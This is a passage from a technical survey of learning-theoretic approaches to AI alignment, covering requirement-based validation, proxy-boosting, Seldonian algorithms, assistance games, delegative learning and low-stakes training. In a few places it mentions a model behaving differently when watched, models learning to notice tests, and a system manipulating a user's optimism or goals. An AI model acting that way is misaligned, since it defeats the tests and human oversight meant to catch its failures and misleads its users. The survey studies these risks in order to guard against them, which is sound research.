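A designer may not need to know the size of the gap, only that serious failures are rare. The paper's other test asks what share of requirements the model misses by more than a margin $\gamma$. The evaluator draws requirements, tests the model on a few examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. To certify, with confidence $1-\delta$, that this share is at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough to use

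$$\Big\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil\ \text{requirements with}\ \Big\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\Big\rceil\ \text{examples each.}$$

For at most 1% of requirements missed by more than 0.1, at 95% confidence, this means 600 requirements with 35 examples each.

| Test (95% confidence) | Fresh requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to within 0.1, simple method | 3,506 | 70,120 |
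| Gap to within 0.1, multilevel method | about 1.05 million | about 4.05 million |
| At most 1% missed by more than 0.1 | 600 | 21,000 |

The proof resembles the one for checking a policy in a simulator. With 35 examples, the test detects a violation of more than 0.1 at least half the time. If more than 1% of requirements have such a violation, each draw exposes one with probability at least 0.005, and the chance that 600 draws expose none is below 5%. The factor of two in the formula makes up for the violations that the test misses. Reaching the same conclusion from the average squared violation would require estimating that average to within about 0.0001, for which the simple method would need 3.5 billion fresh requirements.

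A good model can fail this test. If its true loss on a requirement equals the threshold, its measured loss on a small sample will exceed the threshold about half the time. To guarantee a 90% chance of passing all 600 tests with 35 examples each, standard bounds require the model's true loss to be about 0.35 below every threshold. With 1,000 examples each, 0.07 is enough.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody uses the results to choose or improve the model. Testing several candidate models needs few extra requirements if the developers fix all the candidates in advance. For 100 models, 1,521 requirements are enough to certify any of them at the same standard. But if the developers look at the failures, repair the model and test it again on the same requirements, those requirements have become training data, and the second result can't certify how the model performs on the other requirements.

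### Proxy-boosting

Training a model to meet many requirements at once is harder than checking whether it meets them. Minimising the average loss brings back the original problem, since good results on one requirement can offset failures on another. Gradient methods can't directly minimise the number of violations, because a small change in the model usually leaves that number the same. *Proxy-boosting* (the paper calls each requirement a proxy) avoids both problems by training a series of models on weighted averages of the losses and changing the weights between rounds.

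The method assumes a form of realizability with a margin, meaning that a single model in the class meets almost every requirement in $\mathcal T$ by at least $\gamma$. It also assumes a training procedure, or *oracle*, that takes any weighting of the training requirements and returns a model whose weighted average loss is within $\xi<\gamma$ of the lowest possible. Together, these assumptions ensure that every trained model's weighted average loss is at least $\rho=\gamma-\xi$ below the weighted average of the thresholds, though the model may exceed some individual thresholds.

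The method gives all $n$ training requirements equal weight at first. Each round then has three steps:

1. The oracle trains a model with the current weights.
2. The learner tests that model on fresh examples of every training requirement and records by how much its average loss is above or below each threshold.
3. It multiplies each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the recorded difference and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

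After $B$ rounds, the output is an ensemble that picks one of the $B$ models at random each time it is used.

Suppose a car may brake late in at most 20% of emergencies, both in rain and in snow. A "rain model" brakes late 5% of the time in rain and 25% in snow, a "snow model" brakes late 25% of the time in rain and 5% in snow, and a third model brakes late 18% of the time in both. With equal weights on rain and snow, the rain and snow models tie for the lowest average, so the oracle may return the rain model. That model exceeds the limit in snow, so the weight on snow rises slightly, and the oracle returns the snow model in the next round. The weights then become equal again, and the two models keep alternating. The resulting ensemble brakes late 15% of the time in each kind of weather, so it meets both requirements, even though it uses the rain model on half its trips in snow. The oracle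 never returns the third model under any weighting, although it is the only model that meets both requirements by itself.

The theorem covers only the ensemble's average loss. It works because a requirement that the models kept violating would gain weight exponentially, and the oracle would then have to deal with it to keep the weighted average below the thresholds. With one fresh example per requirement in each round and $\eta=\rho/2$, it is enough to run

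$$B\ge\frac{32\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{\rho^2}$$

rounds for the ensemble to meet every training requirement with a margin of $\rho/4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 requirements, $\rho=0.2$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 6,089 rounds, each of which calls for a trained model. Ten times as many requirements would raise the number only to 7,924, but halving $\rho$ would multiply it by four.

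Under the theorem's more general bound, 300 rounds are enough to meet all 100 requirements, though with almost no margin, if each round uses 100 fresh examples per requirement and the learning rate is about 0.18. Even 300 training runs would be infeasible for a large model trained from scratch, and the count leaves out the data and computing power that the oracle uses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the oracle as an assumption about the learning procedure and do not claim that ordinary gradient descent satisfies it.

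### Fixed lists of constraints

A single requirement in Aligned-PAC has the same form as a constraint in *PAC constrained learning*, where a designer minimises one main loss while keeping others below fixed limits. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) call a class of models *PACC learnable* if a learner can, with high probability, come within $\varepsilon$ of the best main loss that the constraints allow and exceed no limit on an average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. They prove that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable without constraints. The number of examples needed from each distribution is also of the same order. A known list of requirements therefore does not greatly increase the data needed, but the theorem does not cover requirements missing from the list.

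Finding a neural network that meets the constraints is harder than getting enough data. Chamon and Ribeiro give each constraint a weight that rises while the model violates it, much like the weights in proxy-boosting. They show that this works up to a fixed error that depends on how rich the class of networks is and how strict the constraints are. They place this error in the main loss, not in the constraints. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), however, say in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that earlier guarantees of this kind allow violations that no amount of data can remove.

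Their explanation fits the rain and snow models. When the problem is not convex, the Lagrange multipliers determine only an average over several near-best models, none of which has to meet the constraints on its own. This is why some earlier methods also return a random mixture. Rahimi and colleagues define the *closure-realization gap*, which measures how far the model class is from containing a single model that behaves like the average. If the gap is zero and some further conditions hold, a single model is enough.

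### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, put the constraint on the training algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, let the user define a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the algorithm has to satisfy

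$$\Pr\big[g(a(D))\le 0\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In simulations of insulin treatment for diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

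Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the idea to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then optimise the language model for helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, and run a separate safety test on the result. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

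The guarantee is relative to the learned harm score, so a harmful answer passes if it is scored as harmless. The guarantee also limits only the average score. If harmless answers score −1 and harmful ones 5, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time averages −0.4 and meets a limit of zero. The position of zero is also uncertain, because the harm score is learned from comparisons, which determine it only up to an added constant. Changing that constant can change which models meet the limit.

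*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has trained. The Aligned-PAC tests can at least assess anyone's model. The two approaches differ more in what they try to cover. Thomas and colleagues state that the Seldonian framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. Aligned-PAC tries to cover some of it by testing requirements the learner has not seen, provided they can come up in $\mathcal T$.

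### A driving test for values

An evaluator who can assume more about the system needs far fewer questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a short test, like a driving test, that any robot can take. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

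For example, a delivery robot can wait, take a safe route that delivers one parcel, or take a short cut that delivers two and breaks a vase. A person who gives a parcel the weight 1 and a broken vase −5 prefers the safe route. A robot with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ makes the same choice if

$$w_1>0\quad\text{and}\quad w_1>2w_1+w_2 .$$

The robot must value delivering parcels, and it must dislike breaking a vase more than it likes delivering a parcel. Two questions about its preferences are enough to check both requirements. A robot that assigns a weight of 1 to delivering a parcel and −2 to breaking a vase passes because it would still choose the safe route, even though its reward differs from the person's.

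In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two such questions were also enough to verify any robot of this kind. In a driving simulator with artificial human preferences, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of these tests had six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward, if the tester can freely design the test environments and see the robot's complete policy in each.

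The robot is assumed to always maximise one fixed reward, so a few answers determine what it will do everywhere else. If its reward includes a feature that the tester left out, such as whether anyone is watching, those answers are no longer enough. If the robot is not assumed to be rational, watching what it does in a state cannot prove exact alignment, because it might act differently the next time. The Aligned-PAC tests assume nothing about how the model works, which is one reason they need hundreds of requirements instead of two questions.

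### From training requirements to unseen ones

According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, proxy-boosting has a close predecessor in *multi-distribution learning*, which uses reweighting and adaptive sampling to find a model that does well on every distribution in a given collection. Jonathan Baxter's 2000 model of learning goes further and draws the tasks themselves at random, but it uses what the tasks have in common to learn a separate solution for each. In Aligned-PAC, a single model must meet requirements of different kinds, including ones it has never encountered.

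Nobody has proved when this happens. The theorem on proxy-boosting covers only the training requirements, and the validation theorems provide a way to detect a failure to generalise but not to prevent one. The paper has no measure like the alignment dimension that would determine when generalisation occurs.

If a learner knows the exact losses and finds a model in a finite class $\mathcal H$ that meets all $n$ training requirements, then with confidence $1-\delta$ that model violates at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the population of requirements once $n\ge\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, keeping violations below 1% would take about 1.1 trillion training requirements. Checking one finished model to the same standard, again with exact losses, takes 300 requirements. Real networks often generalise far better on ordinary examples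 than such bounds suggest, but this may not hold for requirements.

The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps capable behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour that matches human values. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question which optimisers and network designs favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. It also notes a significant gap between how models are usually trained and theoretical accounts of that training.

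### Who writes the requirements

Every guarantee in the framework depends on $\mathcal T$, which the designer has to choose. Suppose $\mathcal T$ contains 1,000 equally likely requirements, of which 990 are variations on staying in lane. A model that satisfies all 990 but completely fails the other ten violates 1% of the requirements, so it meets the standard in the earlier example. The thresholds stop good imitation from making up for collisions within a single score, but many easy requirements can still outweigh a few vital ones. The designer can solve this by giving the vital ones more weight, if they know which ones are vital.

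Let $\mathcal T$ be the distribution from which requirements are drawn, and let $\mathcal T^*$ be the distribution that would represent the intention faithfully. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of requirements. A model that violates a share $\varepsilon$ of requirements under $\mathcal T$ violates at most $\varepsilon+d$ under $\mathcal T^*$. More draws from $\mathcal T$ can reduce the uncertainty about $\varepsilon$ but provide no information about $d$. The specification gap has moved from the reward function to the list of requirements, where it may be easier to find and correct.

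Writing thousands of varied requirements by hand would be slow, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI system. Given a description of the intended behaviour, it could propose requirements, construct situations that test them, and suggest losses and thresholds. It could also study how candidate models fail and look for missing requirements. Developers already use AI systems to write tests of model behaviour and to search for prompts that cause failures.

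The generator and the learner may have the same blind spots, especially if they come from the same language model. Suppose that 5% of what people want from a driving model concerns black ice, but the generator never produces a requirement about it. The learner then trains without any such requirement, and the 600 generated requirements held back for validation omit it too, so the model can pass every test and still fail 5% of what people want. Requirements from an independent source would reveal the omission. If people wrote the 600, for example, at least one would almost certainly concern black ice.

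A related worry, from a discussion of the forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, is that AI-generated training situations may be shallow and lack detail. A commenter adds that training on them seemed to make models better at noticing tests, and that some of the models' good behaviour depended on noticing. If so, success on generated requirements would not carry over to real use, even if the list of requirements were complete.

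A generator that adapts to the learner's weaknesses could produce more informative requirements than a fixed one. But its requirements would no longer be independent draws from one distribution, so the validation theorems would not apply to them. A developer could use the adaptive generator for training and keep a fixed, independent source for the final test.

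## Learning the user's goal while acting on it

A list of requirements has to exist before anyone can train or test a system on it. An assistant working alongside a person can also learn what they want as it goes, by asking, watching, or letting them take the next step. Each of these has drawbacks, but acting on a wrong guess in the meantime can be far worse.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. At each step both players see the state $s_t$, choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and receive the same reward. The robot starts with a prior distribution $P_0$ over $\theta$ and updates it by observing what the human does. The solution is the pair of policies that maximises

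$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P_0}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*. They differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in that the robot does not adopt the human's reward as its own. If a robot learns by watching someone that they want coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

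Suppose a test fails, and the program-repair agent has two possible explanations. There is a 70% chance that the code is wrong and the user wants it repaired, and a 30% chance that the specification has changed and the user wants a new test. The right choice scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and asking the user subtracts 1 because it interrupts them.

| What the agent does | Code is wrong | Specification has changed | Average |
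|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Rewrites the test | −10 | 10 | −4 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking a question reduces the agent's reward, and the reward contains no bonus to offset this. The agent can make up the loss only if the answer changes what it does next, so an agent that is more than 95% sure of the goal does better to act immediately.

A wrong prior can make the agent skip a question it should ask. If it is 99% sure that the code is wrong, it expects 9.8 from repairing the code without asking. If the true probability is 70%, it gets 4 on average, when asking would have given it 9. A prior of zero is worse, because Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the user says. Some users may want the agent to leave both files alone, and an agent that gives this goal no probability can never learn it.

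A wrong model of the user does similar damage. If users answer correctly 72% of the time but the agent assumes they are always right, it expects to earn 9 by asking but earns 3.4 on average, less than the 4 it would earn without asking. An agent that treats answers as random noise never asks, so it earns 4 even when the user is always right and asking would earn 9.

In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many goals for which the same path is best.

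People also have reason to act differently when a robot is learning from them. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose $\theta=0.49$.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value |
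|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Two staples would be the better choice if the robot were not there. But a robot that takes this as an expert demonstration infers that $\theta$ is below one half, acts on the average of the remaining values (0.25), and makes only staples. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is best whenever $1+50$ exceeds both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds for $\theta$ between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert working alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

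So a robot that assumes people act as if it were absent gives them an incentive to act differently. The navigation task used algorithms rather than people as demonstrators. With 500 randomly drawn goals, demonstrations that took the robot's learning into account led to lower regret than expert ones.

Finding the best pair of policies is very hard in games where both players have private information, but here only the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible goals. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about the goal $\theta$. The reduced problem still has a huge number of actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts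 the complexity of solving it by an exponential factor and removes the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

All these solutions still depend on a model of how the human behaves. The original reduction makes the stronger assumption that both players follow a jointly computed plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow it.

### Regret on the user's own goal

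The solution to an assistance game is best on average over the prior. In the repair example, an agent that is 96% sure of the goal acts without asking, and the 4% of users who have a different goal get −10. Learning theorists usually require a stronger guarantee, a bound on regret that holds for every hypothesis in a class. If regret grows more slowly than the time horizon, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero whichever hypothesis is true.

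*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out a research programme to obtain such guarantees for AI agents in general. Kosoy proposes that an AI system is aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. The system can still reach better conclusions than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence.

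Ordinary regret bounds fail when mistakes can be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon once the agent enters it. The paper's example has two worlds and two actions. In the first world, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 at every step, while a single use of action $b$ leads to a state with no further reward. In the second world, the actions are swapped. The actions could be two undocumented commands, one of which wipes the only copy of a program.

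Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's first action is $a$. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_1\ \ge\ (1-p)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_2\ \ge\ p\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The two right-hand sides add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so regret is at least half of this in one of the worlds. With $\gamma=0.999$, this lower bound is about 500 out of a possible 1,000. A better algorithm can't avoid it, because the learner has no data before its first action and that action may be fatal.

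Most published bounds avoid the problem, some by assuming that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or don't count the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot whose simulator leaves out part of the real world.

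Planning is also harder when there are traps. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the policy that does best on average is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases), including when there are only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic.

Some environments would be hard to learn even without traps. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after entering a 20-digit binary password. The password takes 20 bits to describe, but finding it by trial and error takes about 500,000 attempts on average. A useful bound therefore can't depend only on how simple the environment is to describe.

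### Letting the user take the dangerous steps

In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can, at each step, let a human adviser act instead. The adviser chooses from the same actions as the agent, and the agent sees both the choice and its result. Kosoy assumes that the adviser is *$\epsilon$-sane*, meaning that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

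The agent begins with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, pick a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and plan to follow its optimal policy.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that remains. If all of them give the adviser some chance of taking this action in this state, take it. Otherwise delegate.
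3. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

In the two-world example, the adviser uses only $a$ in the first world and only $b$ in the second. Neither action passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. If the adviser uses $a$, the agent rules out the second hypothesis and can use $a$ from then on without help. Because the adviser is competent, the agent can learn from its choice what it could not have learned safely on its own.

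The adviser can be safe but still perform poorly. If ten buttons are all harmless but only one gives a reward, someone who presses them at random meets the assumption for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would get a tenth of the attainable reward, while Kosoy's agent learns which button gives the reward.

Her theorem measures regret as a share of the maximum return. Averaged over the hypotheses, it is at most

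$$C\Big(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{u}+\frac{u}{\eta}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)\Big),\qquad u=\frac{T\,(1-\gamma)}{\eta}\,\ln N,$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. A low threshold $\eta$ makes it less likely that the agent discards the true hypothesis, but the agent then takes longer to rule out false ones. If $\eta$ shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. A horizon 10,000 times as long then cuts the bound on the share of reward lost to a tenth. The bound on the number of delegations rises only tenfold, so the adviser is needed on a much smaller fraction of steps.

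This proves that learning with traps is possible, but the bound is far from practical. With 1,000 hypotheses, ten actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=1$, its worst-case version guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about $10^{20}$ steps. The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to choose the horizon in advance.

The reward function is also known and is the same under every hypothesis. The theorem is therefore about learning an environment safely, and the user's goal must be obtained another way.

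Its assumption about the adviser is also strict. A surgeon who makes a fatal error once in 10,000 operations does not meet it. Worse, an agent that knew the surgeon sometimes took the fatal action would count that action as safe.

A different approach, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls *expanding safety envelope*, starts from a set of actions already known to be safe. The agent explores those, which may reveal more safe actions for it to explore in turn. The guarantee compares the agent only with policies built from actions it could discover this way.

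### No worse than the user alone

Kosoy's *Hippocratic principle* allows for a fallible user. It requires that an AI system not make the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, worse than if the user had carried on alone. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) explains *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, a protocol Kosoy designed to meet this requirement.

The user and the system share one keyboard. The user is working on a hard task and regularly reports a "timeline", her estimates of how likely she is to have succeeded or failed after an hour, a day or a month without more help. At first the system mostly watches, learning what she tends to do and which actions tend to make her more optimistic later. The timelines replace the known reward function of delegative learning.

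The protocol uses a form of quantilization because the system's predictions may be wrong. If the system searched all possible actions for the one it predicted would make the user most optimistic, it could choose a fatal action that looks excellent. Suppose she reports a 40% chance of eventual success and at most a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. The system then draws five plans for that hour from its model of what she would do, and picks the one it expects to leave her most confident.

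Even if the system always mistakes a trap for the best plan, it has at most about a 5% chance of choosing one, because each of the five draws has at most a 1% chance of producing a trap. If the chosen plan would otherwise raise her chance of success to 50%, her worst-case chance is $0.95\times50\%=47.5\%$, and the system should take over for the hour. If the plan would raise it only to 42%, her worst-case chance is 39.9%, and the system should leave the keyboard to her. Because a quantilizer's risk multiplies over successive steps, it is useful that the system repeats the calculation every hour, so that the extra risk has to be justified each time.

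The limit also restricts manipulation. A plan that produces false optimism can be chosen only if the user might have followed it herself, and it is at most five times as likely to be chosen as it would be by her.

All of this depends on her estimates of danger. If she puts the chance of disaster in the next hour at 0.1% when it is really 10%, she will think five draws raise the risk to at most 0.5%, when they could raise it to as much as 41%. Because the principle defines alignment by the user's beliefs, a system can satisfy it while making her much worse off, although a rational user deciding whether to switch the system on has no other beliefs to go by.

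The system also needs an accurate model of the user, with a known limit on the model's errors. The protocol specifies what a learner must achieve but does not supply one capable enough to predict a person's work on a hard problem. Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove a regret bound for such a learner without first directly addressing the goals it might form on its own.

### Environments too complex to model

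The delegative theorem assumes realizability, meaning that one of the $N$ hypotheses has to be true. This is unrealistic for an agent that deals with people and other AI systems, because its hypotheses have to be simple enough to compute with, and the world contains things at least as complex as the agent. For example, if two agents each predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes.

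Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to obtain guarantees in such cases. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members), and it can leave some matters completely open. Kosoy's example, which Byrnes quotes, is an infinite sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution that fits this description, even if the even-numbered bits follow a pattern that no computer could generate.

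The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for declining to guess. It guesses 0 on odd bits and declines on even ones, which guarantees an average of 0.8. An infra-Bayesian regret bound compares the agent's average with that figure. If the even bits are all 1, an agent that knew this could average 1.0, but the bound uses 1.0 as the benchmark only if the agent's hypothesis class also contains a hypothesis that predicts those bits.

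The same idea can make the repair agent's model of its user less fragile. Instead of assuming an exact error rate, the agent could assume only that users answer correctly at least 80% of the time under either goal. Asking then guarantees an average of at least 5, compared with 4 for repairing the code immediately, so the agent should ask. If it could assume only 72%, it should not. The decision changes at 75%, and above that level the agent doesn't need a theory of how or why people make mistakes.

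The proved results here concern learning and decision-making in general rather than alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists an update rule under which plans made in advance remain optimal after new evidence arrives, and a regret analysis for a class of simple repeated decisions called linear bandits. A 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy on robust online decision making proves much more. Each model in it assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every decision, and nature may choose from that set in response to the learner's past behaviour. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on regret that do not match exactly but are close enough to determine which classes of models are learnable at a power-law rate, meaning that regret grows no faster than the horizon raised to some power below 1.

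The paper generalises a measure called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Kosoy, in a later review of her article, calls a nearly universal theory of regret bounds for episodic learning. Traps need separate treatment because episodic theories let the learner start again. The paper does not address whether a computer could run its methods efficiently.

In Kosoy's 2025 paper on ambiguous online learning, the learner may predict several outcomes at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, if the true rule is that a user will open either the code or the test, listing exactly those two files is the only prediction certain to be correct. Naming just one of them is correct only if the user opens it, and listing every file on the computer is always a mistake. The paper proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors,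 the lowest achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds is always either constant, proportional to $\sqrt N$ or proportional to $N$. Kosoy regards the work as a preliminary step towards a language for hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the world but simple enough to compute with.

### A conjectured protocol for finding the user

In the setups described so far, the designer tells the system who the user is and which actions are hers. *Physicalist Superimitation* is Kosoy's proposal for a system that would infer both. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the protocol "currently informal", and there is no alignment theorem for it.

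The proposal addresses the question of what exactly the system should treat as the user's behaviour. It could be the movement of her muscles, signals in her brain or the readings of a sensor attached to her arm. A system that learns from the sensor might end up serving the sensor's readings instead of the person. Observed behaviour also does not show what she would have done in other circumstances. The protocol would handle these problems as follows:

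1. For each hypothesis about the universe, work out which computations the universe is running, and which of those computations are agents.
2. Identify the user among those agents. If there is no user or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function from her whole policy, including what she would have done in situations that never arose.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user.

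The first step needs a test of what counts as an agent. Kosoy proposes scoring a policy by how well it pursues some goal, minus the goal's complexity. Roughly, if the goal takes 100 bits to describe and any program that pursues it as well as the policy does needs at least 600 bits, the score is 500. A goal invented to reward exactly what the policy does takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so the policy's score for that goal is close to zero. Kosoy argues that this measure could overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that behaviour fits any goal. Her first conjecture, that a perfect agent's goal is essentially unique, was false, though other versions may hold.

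The second step would use causation to identify the user. For example, the system might start in a room where one person can see everything it outputs and a camera shows it much of what the person does. No other agent would have such a short causal loop with the system early on. The system would pursue only the goals the person had before its first output, so it would gain nothing by changing what she wants. But the room must contain no other agent, and Kosoy warns that a badly set threshold could make the system serve a fly instead of the person.

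Even a system with the right goal could go wrong if it started from different beliefs than the user's. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar conclusions. Ordinary Bayesian agents may not, because each one's prior is about its own observations. For instance, an influential agent might conclude that someone is simulating the world for its benefit, while a less influential one nearby would see little reason to think so. It is unclear whether the conjecture covers people.

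The underlying theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also restricted which values an agent could have. If a user thought that running certain computations was bad, perhaps because they amount to suffering, the system would have to ignore this. The later review calls this restriction by far the biggest problem with the framework and reports a proposed solution.

### When no single decision matters much

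Much of this machinery exists because a single action can be catastrophic. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, considers the opposite case, calling a situation *low-stakes* if, in words Byrnes quotes, "we care very little about any small number of decisions". He reduces alignment in such a situation to finding the right objective and continuing to train on it, because training corrects the system's mistakes before they add up to much.

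A standard result in online learning shows how this can work. Suppose no decision can cost more than $v$, and after each one the learner can score what every policy in a class of $M$ policies would have done. A method that shifts weight towards the policies with the lowest losses so far then keeps the total expected regret over $n$ decisions below

$$v\sqrt{\frac{n\ln M}{2}}.$$

For a million decisions and a million policies, the regret bound is about $2{,}630\,v$. If a bad decision costs at most one dollar, the total regret is at most \$2,630, or about a quarter of a cent per decision. If a bad decision can cost a million dollars, the bound is \$2.6 billion. In a trap, $v$ is as large as the value of the whole future, so the bound guarantees nothing.

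The objective has to be right because its errors don't shrink with training. If the proxy misjudges the loss by up to $0.01\,v$ per decision, the bound on the intended regret rises by as much as $20{,}000\,v$ over the million decisions, nearly eight times the regret from learning. Training also has to continue, and feedback has to arrive quickly. If 10,000 copies of a system make the same mistake before the next update, the total loss can reach $10{,}000\,v$, even though each decision was unimportant.

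Byrnes describes the two lines of work as complementary, because a method like delegation would keep the system out of traps and what remained would be low-stakes. In Kosoy's theorem, delegation avoids traps because the adviser never enters one.

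## When the trained system does not pursue the specified objective

Christiano's argument for low-stakes situations requires both the right objective and training that produces a system that does well on it. Many of the definitions discussed so far share the second requirement. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a robot that fully maximises its proxy, and Cross and colleagues study what happens as optimising power grows without limit.

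Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this requirement the *objective satisfaction assumption*. Let $\hat f$ be the model that training returns, $\mathcal F_\infty$ the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and $L$ the expected loss over the situations the model will meet in use. The assumption is that

$$\hat f\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\infty}L(f).$$

The assumption that a trained system pursues its specified objective holds only if approximation, statistical and optimisation error are all zero. Real networks, datasets and training runs are finite, so Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption almost surely fails, however well the designer specifies the objective.

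This is true, but the assumption is so strict that its failure is weak evidence about safety. A single misclassified image in a billion violates it, and the 2020 definition by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already allows for policies that are only near-best. Where the remaining errors occur matters more. A low average loss can hide failures in rare situations, as it did for the driving model that hit half of all hazards, and these failures do more harm if such situations become common after deployment.

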